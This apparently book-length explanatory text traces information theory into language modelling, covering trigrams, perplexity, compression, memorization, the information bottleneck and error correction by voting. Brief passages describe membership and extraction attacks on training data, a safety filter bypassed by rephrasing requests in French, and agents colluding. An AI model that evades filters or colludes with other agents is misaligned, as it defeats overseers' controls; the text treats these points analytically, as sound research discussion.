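The group began with an artificial grammar that produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". IBM had written the grammar, so it knew P(W) exactly. Around 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate P(W). A linguist on the team had offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did, and the group settled for trigrams, in which the probability of each word depends only on the two words before it.

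A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 125 billion possible trigrams, and most of them never occur in any sample. If the model gave those a probability of zero, the recognizer could never choose a sentence that contained one, however clear the recording. Jelinek's group therefore smoothed the probabilities by mixing three estimates:

P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency counted in the sample, and the weights λ add up to 1. A trigram that doesn't appear in the sample still gets some probability if its last word is common.

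Trigrams cannot handle the nested sentences in Chomsky's argument. But Church (2007), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, recalled that attempts to capture unusual long-distance dependencies tended to fix a few rare cases and break more common ones. In his account, statistical methods revived around 1990 for practical reasons, because far more text had become available and funders were tired of ambitious projects that failed.

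The group also needed to measure how hard a recognition task was. Its competitors used the average number of words that could come next, which Jelinek considered a false measure. IBM instead used perplexity, which Kallini and colleagues later used to test GPT-2. For a grammar with known probabilities, perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy per word, rather than the cross-entropy.

Suppose that half the positions in a text allow only one word and the other half allow 99 equally likely words. The average number of options is 50, but the perplexity is only about 10. The entropy is 0 bits at half the positions and 6.6 bits at the rest, which averages 3.3 bits, and 2^3.3 is about 10. Jelinek reported a perplexity of about 7 for IBM's artificial grammar and only 2 for the language that his competitors were trying to recognize. Perplexity measures only part of the difficulty of recognizing speech,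 because it doesn't account for how similar the words sound. It also depends on how the text is divided into units, so two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models divide the same text in the same way.

### Translation as decoding

Weaver had suggested a similar approach to translation. In a 1947 letter, quoted in a lecture from Stanford, he imagined that a Russian article was "really written in English" but coded in strange symbols. Jelinek's group took up the idea forty years later. To translate a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E that maximizes

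P(F|E) × P(E)

as if the speaker had thought in English and a noisy channel had turned the words into French. The group submitted its first results to a 1988 conference, where an anonymous reviewer rejected them with the remark "The crude force of computers is not science."

Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, argued that Weaver's plan had failed mainly for lack of computing power and machine-readable text. They had about 100 million words of Canadian parliamentary debates, which by law are kept in both English and French. In their channel model, each English word produces zero or more French words, which can then change position. The program had to estimate which words matched from the paired sentences alone. It started by treating every match as equally likely. It then used these probabilities to weight the possible alignments of each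 sentence pair, recalculated the probabilities from the weighted alignments, and repeated the process. By the final estimate, when "hear" produces any French word, that word is "bravo" 99% of the time, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

In a test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program translated 73 new sentences. Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the results reasonable, although only 5% matched the official translation exactly. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch. According to *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), this work launched the field that led to Google Translate and Microsoft Translator.

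The channel in this method is a fiction, since French speakers do not think in English, and no one calculated its capacity. The group borrowed only Shannon's decoding rule and his practice of estimating probabilities from data. These let it handle two problems separately, using the channel model mainly to match words and the language model to keep the English fluent. The group also tested its program on new sentences, the kind of experimental check Shannon had asked for in 1956.

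### Prediction as the whole task

A trigram model treats "cat" and "kitty" as no more related than "cat" and "parliament". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network that could use similarities between words to make its predictions. *Large Language Model Applications* (Ippolito and Diaz, 2026) illustrates the goal with a model trained on "The cat ate tuna for dinner", which should also rate "The kitty consumed fish for supper" as likely, even if that sentence was not in its training data. Later networks used longer contexts and much more text.

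Today's language models are first trained on the same task. The network takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the surprisal of the token that came next, which is −log₂ of the probability the network assigned to it. The training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data.

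IBM's systems combined a language model with a separate channel model. But many tasks can be written as a text to continue, such as a French sentence followed by "In English:". A model that predicts the continuation directly estimates P(E|F), the probability of the English given the French, so it doesn't need a channel model. Many systems now use a general-purpose language model instead.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

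The average loss is the cross-entropy, which is the length of a code built on the model's probabilities. Arithmetic coding, which engineers developed in the 1970s, produces such a code. It represents a whole text by one number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the text is "the cat sat":

1. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first words, in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives "the" a probability of 1/2, "the" might get the range from 0 to 0.5.
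2. It divides that range among the words that could follow "the". If "cat" has a probability of 1/4 and comes second in the list, after another word with 1/4, it gets 0.125 to 0.25.
3. It divides again. If "sat" has a probability of 1/2 and comes last, it gets 0.1875 to 0.25.

Every number in the final range begins with 0.0011 in binary, and no number outside it does, so the encoder sends 0011. The decoder runs the same model, much like the identical twin in Shannon's guessing experiment. It finds that the number lies in the range for "the", uses the model to work out what could follow "the", and continues in this way. The probability of the text is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16, and −log₂(1/16) is 4, the number of digits sent. In general, the code exceeds the summed loss by at most two bits, however long the text is, so training a model to predict is the same as training it to compress.

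Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how far this goes. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small grey image patches and recorded speech. One of their models was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and had trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
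|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2, used in 7-Zip | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG for images, FLAC for audio | – | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's summary gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla beat formats designed for pictures and sound because it could pick up the statistics of each sample as it read. The small network could not do this, and it more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

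The table's figures exclude the model itself, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so one gigabyte of text sent with the model comes to about 14,000% of its original size. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, still compresses the text to 17.7% when its own size is included, although it had trained on a tenth of that text. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so part of its result on text may come from recall.

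Later researchers treated compression mainly as a way to evaluate models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models that compress text better tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how much compression they achieve relative to the computation they use. To avoid testing memorized text, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on text published in July 2026. The best model in its main table, Gemma-4-31B, compressed English fiction to 0.73 bits per byte and news to 0.60. Shannon had estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter from the guesses of a person who saw about 100 letters of context. The comparison is rough, because the models have much more context and must predict capitals and punctuation, which Shannon left out.

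Tan and colleagues also found that compression improves steadily with model size, and that models that compress better tend to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This correlation makes compression a useful indicator of ability, but it doesn't show that lowering the loss will improve any particular skill.

### How much a model can memorize

A model can predict a text well because it has learned general patterns or because it has stored that text. If a model correctly completes "2^100 =", it may have stored the answer or be able to multiply. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training models on random data.

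Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token carries exactly 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random data has no patterns to learn, so encoding a sequence with a model that wasn't trained on it takes at least 704 bits on average. If encoding it with a trained model takes only 204 bits, that model must have stored the other 500. The total savings across all the training sequences are the amount the model has memorized.

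Models with enough parameters memorized small datasets completely. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at a value that Morris and colleagues took as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Across models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision raised the capacity by only 9%.

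These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data. They also depend on the set-up, so the commonly quoted 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues does not apply to every network. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for a small trained network and cites an earlier estimate of about 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues on small networks that memorized random labels, and found about 0.78. All these estimates are well below the 16 bits that a 16-bit parameter could hold in principle.

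For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more data. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the smaller model needs 60, they count the 40-bit difference as memorized. Once the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about each text and its predictions of new text improved.

### Does private training data leak?

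At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for only about 0.002 bits per token, so the model cannot have memorized most of its training data.

Morris and colleagues tested what this means for two kinds of attack. In a membership attack, someone tries to find out whether a text was in the training data, here by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the attack scored 96% with a small training set and 55% with one nine times as large, where 50% is no better than guessing. In an extraction attack, someone gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. With large training sets, the models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never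 seen, so general patterns were enough to explain the successful extractions.

These results are reassuring only about the average text. A capacity of 29 billion bits is enough for more than 800 million random ten-digit phone numbers, and a particular person's number could be among them. Morris and colleagues also removed duplicates from their data, but a model has more opportunities to memorize a text that appears many times in its training set. Their membership attack used only the loss, so a better attack might succeed where it failed. In some cases the membership attack scored 97% when extraction recovered nothing, so failing to extract a text does not show that the model holds no information about it. A developer who wants to protect private records therefore has to test for those records or leave them out of the training data.

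### What a low loss guarantees

A model with a low cross-entropy predicts text well on average, if the text comes from the same source as the test sample. The cross-entropy is the entropy of the text plus the divergence of the model from the text's true distribution. Nobody knows the entropy of English exactly, so the cross-entropy doesn't show how much the model could still improve.

A low loss does not guarantee truth. Suppose that 70% of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gives "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1% has a loss of 2.00 bits. The second model is closer to the truth, but training would push it towards the first.

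Real models can favour correct answers more than their frequency in the training data would predict when errors have no pattern. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. Copying the training frequencies would give 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it got 49%, and models of up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

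Krestnikov had expected models to favour truth because true answers are easier to compress, but he withdrew the claim after two experiments failed to support it. The models also shifted some probability to the truth from one false rule, which altered only a single step of each solution, and he could not explain why. His models were far smaller than commercial ones, and most of his data was artificial. Still, the results suggest that training filters out some unpredictable errors but not consistent falsehoods, such as popular myths. Detecting false answers requires other methods, such as the semantic entropy described in a later section.

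A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models answer the same set of two-option questions. The first always gives the right option a probability of 51%, so its first choice is always right, but its average loss is 0.97 bits. The second gives the right option 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth, so it gets a tenth of the questions wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.15 bits. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) showed that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one. They also proved that if a model of the usual type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that the same model predicts wrongly despite a very low perplexity.

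The loss also does not measure how much an error matters. Leaving out "not" in a medical instruction may add no more bits to the loss than choosing an unusual adjective, because cross-entropy contains nothing like Shannon's function ρ, which scores the harm of each substitution. Nor do good predictions of single tokens ensure good long texts. Delétang and colleagues point out that small errors often accumulate when a model continues its own output.

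A low loss is also not evidence of good aims. The training text includes writing by honest people and by swindlers, and a model has to predict both to reach a low loss. Ippolito and Diaz describe the layers of control that developers add after this training to make a model useful and steerable. Two models with the same loss can also behave differently in situations that the text rarely covers, such as running commands on a company's computers, so developers have to test that behaviour separately.

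## The information bottleneck as an explanation of deep learning

A neural network can have enough parameters to memorize its whole training set and still make good predictions on new data. Researchers disagree about what explains this success, which they call generalization. One proposal is that networks learn to discard the details of their input that don't help with the task. This idea comes from an extension of Shannon's theory that defines relevant information mathematically.

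### Keeping what predicts a target

A transcript of a speech has far less entropy than a recording of it but keeps all the words. Shannon's theory allows for such reductions through a function, ρ, that scores errors, but nobody knows the right ρ for speech. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) replaced ρ with a second variable, Y, that the shortened version should help to predict. For a recording, Y might be the words, or the speaker's identity if the aim is to recognize voices. Naftali Tishby was a computer scientist, William Bialek a biophysicist, and Fernando Pereira a language researcher who tested Chomsky's sentence a year later.

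Their method replaces the input X with a summary T, chosen to minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the input, and the second contains the number it keeps about the target. The parameter β sets how many extra bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one more bit about the target. If β is zero, the best summary is the same for every input, and as β grows, the summary becomes more detailed.

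Suppose that four kinds of cloud are equally common, and that rain follows two of them 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Three possible summaries are:

| Summary | Bits about the cloud | Bits about rain |
|---|---|---|
| The exact kind | 2 | 0.53 |
| "Rainy" or "dry" kind | 1 | 0.53 |
| The same word for every cloud | 0 | 0 |

Merging the kinds that give the same forecast saves one bit and loses no information about rain. Of these three summaries, the second is best if β is above 1.88, and the third is best below that. If rain followed one of the rainy kinds 90% of the time and the other 80%, merging them would lose a little information about rain, and β would determine whether the saving was worth the loss.

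Tishby and colleagues proved that the best summary assigns an input x to a summary t with a probability proportional to

p(t) exp[−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t))]

The KL divergence here takes the place of ρ. It measures the harm of replacing x with t by how much the forecast of Y changes. People still decide what is relevant, but by choosing Y, and they also need to know the joint probabilities of X and Y.

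### Fit first, then compress

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. In a simple network, a layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, so the data-processing inequality implies that no layer can contain more information about the input or the target than the previous one. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer as a point, with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other, and tracking how the points move during training.

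Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby carried out this plan on a small artificial task in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). The network had to learn a yes-or-no rule for the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits. Its layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and its neurons used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They trained 50 such networks from random starting weights, each on a random 85% of the patterns. To calculate the mutual information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin its output fell into for each pattern.

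The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. The change came at about the time the training steps stopped pointing in a consistent direction and became mostly random. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that this random motion causes the loss of information, called compression, and that compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting (fitting the training data much better than new data).

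One of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results complicates this account. When they trained the networks on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase reduced the information about the correct label. They attributed most of this overfitting to the compression, and acknowledged that the two phases still had to be confirmed on larger problems.

### What the curves measured

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result, then replaced the tanh activation function with ReLU, which many practical networks use. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training and showed no compression phase. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks that classified handwritten digits.

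A model with a single hidden neuron explains the difference between tanh and ReLU. The neuron multiplies a random input by a weight w and applies tanh, and the experimenter sorts the outputs into 30 bins. When w is small, all the outputs fall into a few bins near zero. As w grows, they spread out and the measured information rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into two bins and the information drops to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so this measurement produces a rise and then a fall for tanh. With ReLU, positive outputs have no upper limit and keep spreading out as w grows.

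Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two parts of the theory. They removed the randomness by using all the training data at every step, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. They also found that some networks generalized well and others badly, whether or not they compressed. A network can still learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. When 70 of 100 inputs were noise, a simple linear network lost information about those 70 while it was fitting the other 30, not in a later phase.

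Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained why the bins had so much influence. The 4,096 equally likely patterns have an entropy of 12 bits. Because tanh never gives the same output for two different numbers, the exact activations of any layer identify the pattern for almost any choice of weights. Even two neurons are enough, since their activations can differ only in late decimal places and still distinguish the patterns. The true mutual information between the input and any layer is therefore 12 bits throughout training. For a continuous input, the mutual information is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the published curves flattened towards 12 bits.

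The binned measurements had reflected clustering, in which inputs with the same label moved closer together until they fell into the same bins. The network had really changed, but it had lost no information about the input. A defender could reply that a blurred measurement is more meaningful because distinctions in the tenth decimal place are useless in practice. But it is difficult to choose how much to blur. Saxe and colleagues described a family of networks that compute the same function, and so generalize equally well, but have different mutual information once the experimenter adds the same noise to each.

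Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the arbitrary choice by adding noise to the network itself, during both training and use. This made mutual information finite, and in some of these networks it did fall during training, always as clusters tightened. But a network that kept compressing began to do worse on new data late in training. When they constrained its weights to prevent tight clusters, compression almost vanished and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. Accurate measurement also required many samples. Their theorem required four billion for an error of about 10% on one small network, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference.

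### Compression in later experiments

Some replies defended the compression claim by using better bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the spread of the activations and found compression in ReLU networks too. But this doesn't answer the objection from Goldfeld and colleagues, because a deterministic network still doesn't lose information in the way the curves suggest. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) pointed out that bins wider than the gaps between clusters can make the estimate nearly zero.

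Networks with a limited number of possible activations provide a fairer test. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recommended low-precision networks because their mutual information can be calculated exactly. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks with hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. Even with these networks, the sample has to be large enough. A layer of 20 such neurons can have an entropy of up to 20 bits, but 1,000 test inputs can produce at most 1,000 different patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that 10,000 images are enough for about ten neurons.

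Compression was common within the range they considered reliable. In most of the experiments that penalized large weights, the information kept about the input fell by at least a quarter from its peak. One network that read handwritten digits ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits, about the amount needed to tell ten digits apart. But networks that kept less information about the input were not consistently more accurate. The relationship varied with the task, the network's design and the penalty on its weights.

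In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) examined about 500 trained networks of eight designs, including transformers, the design used for language models. All the networks had built-in noise that kept the information finite. Low mutual information did not reliably go with tight clusters, and under some training settings the relationship reversed. One reason is that strong noise lowers the information without tightening the clusters. Adilova and colleagues also point to reversible networks, which generalize as well as the best conventional ones. A reversible layer cannot lose information about its input, so a network can generalize well without losing information at every layer.

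Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) change the theory in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* by measuring synergy, the information that features give together but not separately. For example, you can tell whether two coin tosses match only if you know both results. They found a compression phase with their new measure for all five activation functions they tried, while the standard measure showed one only for tanh. However, they still used bins, and a compression phase in a new quantity does not support the original claim about the old one.

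*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. It follows OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish versions saved during training. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the following text rose first, and then information about the preceding text fell. The 1-billion-parameter model completed only the first phase. Across 47 models from various developers, the ratio of the two quantities, I(T;Y)/I(X;T), had a correlation of 0.52 with scores on six benchmarks.

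To make these estimates, Conklin and colleagues compared the direction of each list of activations with a set of random directions, a smoother form of binning. They say the estimates are useful for comparing models on the same data, and do not claim to measure the true entropy. Goldfeld and colleagues' objection therefore applies to interpreting the estimates as information loss, but not to their correlation with performance. The models' activations may be organized in a way that predicts performance, whether or not information has been lost. The experiment also doesn't show that compression causes the higher scores. A measure of how well activations distinguish answers that people prefer from those they reject predicted the scores better, with a correlation of 0.76.

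### How much the weights reveal about the training data

A separate line of work obtained a theorem about generalization by measuring information in the weights instead of the activations. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treated training as a channel. Its input is the training set S, with n examples, and its output is the learned weights W. They proved that the expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training set is at most

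√(2σ² I(S;W) / n)

Here σ bounds how widely the loss varies between examples, and the information is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). If the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, σ is ½.

The proof compares the real training set with an imaginary one that has nothing to do with the weights:

1. The average loss on a fresh dataset, independent of the weights, is by definition the expected loss on new data.
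2. Like any mutual information, I(S;W) is a KL divergence, here between the real pairing of data and weights and an independent pairing.
3. If that divergence is small, the average loss cannot differ much between the two pairings. Averaging over n examples reduces the variation by a factor of √n, which is why more data tightens the limit.

For example, if the weights carry 100 bits about 10,000 training examples, the expected error rate on new data is at most 5.9 percentage points above the rate in training. If they carry 10,000 bits, the limit is 59 points, which is almost useless. A program that ignores its training data has no expected gap between the two error rates, but it has learned nothing, so a developer needs both a small gap and a low error rate in training.

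The bound is hard to use for large networks. A network with a million 16-bit parameters could hold up to 16 million bits about its training set. A developer who knew only this maximum would need 2.2 billion examples to guarantee a gap below 5 points. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that I(S;W) can even be infinite if training is deterministic, the same problem that undermined the measurements of activations. One way to fix this is to start with a pool of 2n examples, pick half at random for training, and measure how much the weights reveal about which half was picked, much as a membership attack does. This quantity is always finite because the choice contains fewer than 2n bits.

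The same idea also fixed a flaw in the bottleneck theory. Compressed activations are not enough to ensure generalization, because a network can memorize its training examples and still look compressed by the original measure, which does not reflect how the network learned to process its inputs. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues added a term for how much the learned layers depend on the training set. Yang and colleagues call the result the first rigorous generalization guarantee based on the bottleneck.

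Yang and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't require estimating mutual information. They encode the training labels in blocks, using a model trained on the earlier blocks to encode each one, and subtract the final model's code length for the same labels from the total. The difference is the number of extra bits needed because the model was still learning. On two standard sets of small images, the measure's correlation with the generalization gap was above 0.9.

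The bound is most practical when someone can restrict the channel directly. AI agents that design other models may try so many versions on the same validation data that they overfit to it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), one agent tries strategies using the validation data, and a second condenses the best one into a short message. A third agent then builds a model from only that message and the training data. If the message has 100 bits and the validation set has 10,000 examples, the earlier figure of 5.9 points applies, however large the final model is.

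### Why the bound does not cover new situations

Xu and Raginsky assumed that the training examples are independent draws from a distribution, μ, and defined the loss on new data as the average over μ. The proof depends on this because the imaginary dataset also comes from μ.

Suppose a developer trains a filter to block dangerous requests, and training can only choose between two rules. One blocks requests for dangerous help, and the other blocks requests that contain certain English words. The choice carries at most one bit, so with 10,000 examples the gap is at most 0.6 percentage points. If all the training requests are in English and the two rules agree on them, the filter may learn the second rule and make no errors on data from μ. It will then let through dangerous requests in French. The theorem does not rule out this failure, because it only covers data drawn from μ.

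A developer could add an allowance for the change in the data. If new requests come from a distribution μ′ instead of μ, the error rate can change by at most √(D(μ′‖μ)/2), with the divergence in nats. A divergence of only 0.02 allows a change of 10 percentage points. If μ′ includes requests that could never occur under μ, the divergence is infinite and the formula gives no useful limit. Developers rarely know μ′ in advance, and attackers look for inputs that the system's training did not cover.

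Even when the distribution stays the same, the bound limits only the average loss, and a rare failure barely raises that average, however harmful it is. The developer could give harmful failures a much higher loss, but this would usually increase σ and so weaken the guarantee.

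## Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

A low average error rate is not enough when a single error ruins the result. Early computers had thousands of vacuum tubes or relays, and one faulty part could spoil a long calculation. John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. The lectures appeared in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, in a volume that Shannon edited with John McCarthy.

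Shannon's coding theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the encoder and decoder make no mistakes. In von Neumann's model every component has some fixed probability of giving the wrong output, including the components that correct errors. Suppose that three copies of a circuit each err independently with probability η, and that a further component outputs whatever at least two of them report. If this voting component itself gives the wrong output with probability ε, the final error rate is

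ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With a perfect voter, three copies that each err 1% of the time give an error rate of 0.03%. If the voter also errs 1% of the time, the rate is 1.03%, slightly worse than a single copy. Voting after each stage of a long calculation still stops errors from accumulating, but it can't bring the error rate below the voter's own. If the voter's error rate is above one in six, errors accumulate despite the voting, and after enough stages the output is no better than a coin toss.

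Von Neumann avoided relying on any single wire by carrying each digit on a bundle of wires. He read the bundle by the share of wires carrying a 1, and used extra components to push that share back towards 0 or 1 after every operation. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarize the result as showing that enough redundancy drives the probability of error to zero. This holds only if each component is already fairly reliable, and the bundles may need thousands of wires. Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

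Edward Moore and Shannon studied a more forgiving component in *Reliable Circuits Using Less Reliable Relays* (1956). A relay is a switch that closes when current flows through its coil, and theirs sometimes stayed open or closed at the wrong time. Two contacts in a row pass current only if both close, which guards against false closing. Two such pairs side by side also guard against a contact that fails to close. If each contact closes with probability p, the group of four conducts with probability

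1 − (1 − p²)²

When each relay errs 1% of the time in either direction, the group of four fails to conduct 0.04% of the time and conducts wrongly 0.02% of the time. Replacing each relay with another group of four, for a total of 16, brings both rates below one in a million. Moore and Shannon proved that reliable circuits can be built from relays of any quality, provided that current in the coil makes a contact more likely to close. The wiring compensates for the relays' errors, so no component has to count votes, but they assumed that the wiring never fails.

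### A task of a thousand steps

The same arithmetic applies to a language model working through a long task. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. Suppose also that each answer is either right or wrong, and that a program that never fails picks the majority answer.

| Method | Error per step | Success on the whole task |
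|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 1% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 74% |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 0.001% | 99% |
| Majority of three, a tenth of errors shared | 0.12% | 29% |
| Any number of votes, all errors shared | 1% | 0.004% |

The first figure is 0.99^1,000. For the second, a majority of three is wrong if exactly two answers are wrong, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or if all three are, with probability 0.01³. The sum is 0.0298%, so each step is right with probability 0.999702, and 0.999702^1,000 is about 74%. The votes have to come after each step. Comparing three complete attempts at the end would be useless, since nearly every attempt would contain about ten errors.

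In the fourth row, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error shared by every attempt, and the other errors are independent. Extra votes can remove the independent errors but not the shared ones, so the chance of success can't exceed 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, however many answers the program collects. If all the errors are shared, three answers contain no more information than one, so voting doesn't help.

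### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to produce the whole sequence of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

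Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

With two possible answers, the effect of this rule is easy to calculate. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The mirror image swaps k right votes for k wrong ones, so it is less probable by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, where p is the chance that one vote is right. The chance of choosing correctly is therefore

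1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99%, requiring a lead of three gives an error about once in 970,000 steps and takes only 3.06 votes on average. A majority of five errs nearly ten times as often despite using more votes, because it takes five votes on every step, whether easy or doubtful. Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task 99 times as long at the same reliability. A million-step task would succeed 36% of the time with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four.

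The experiment used a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that erred far less than 1% of the time. The system completed all the moves without an error.

The errors were not automatically independent. Some steps had much higher error rates than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two, but there were many more when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Discarding long or misformatted answers hardly changed the average error rate but removed many of the shared errors.

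### Which tasks can be divided this way

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the strategy was already known, a short list of positions contained everything the next call needed, and each step had one correct answer that a program could match exactly. An ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment is evidence about error correction rather than about solving hard problems. Meyerson and colleagues tested execution, which they distinguish from insight, the invention of a plan. They also had agents vote on how to divide a problem, and report promising preliminary results on multiplying large numbers.

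The method quickly becomes impractical as each call handles more steps. With a 1% error rate per step, a call that handles 100 steps gets all of them right only 37% of the time, and the number of calls needed to get enough matching answers grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. Voting on larger pieces of work also requires a way to recognize equivalent answers, because two different programs can both work.

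METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a typical long task very differently in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When someone debugs a complex system, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of what they have already tried. Nobody can list the steps in advance, and a short summary may leave out a detail that matters later. Some parts, such as copying data or running a known test, may still divide cleanly into separate steps.

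Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps would also make AI safer, because developers could restrict and audit what each agent sees and agents would find it harder to collude. They did not test this. But an agent that sees only one step is less likely to notice that the whole plan is harmful, so somebody would have to check the plan separately.

### When models make the same mistake

Different models often fail together, so using several of them does not ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so replacing weak models with stronger ones in a vote can reduce the number of errors but make the remaining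 ones harder to outvote.

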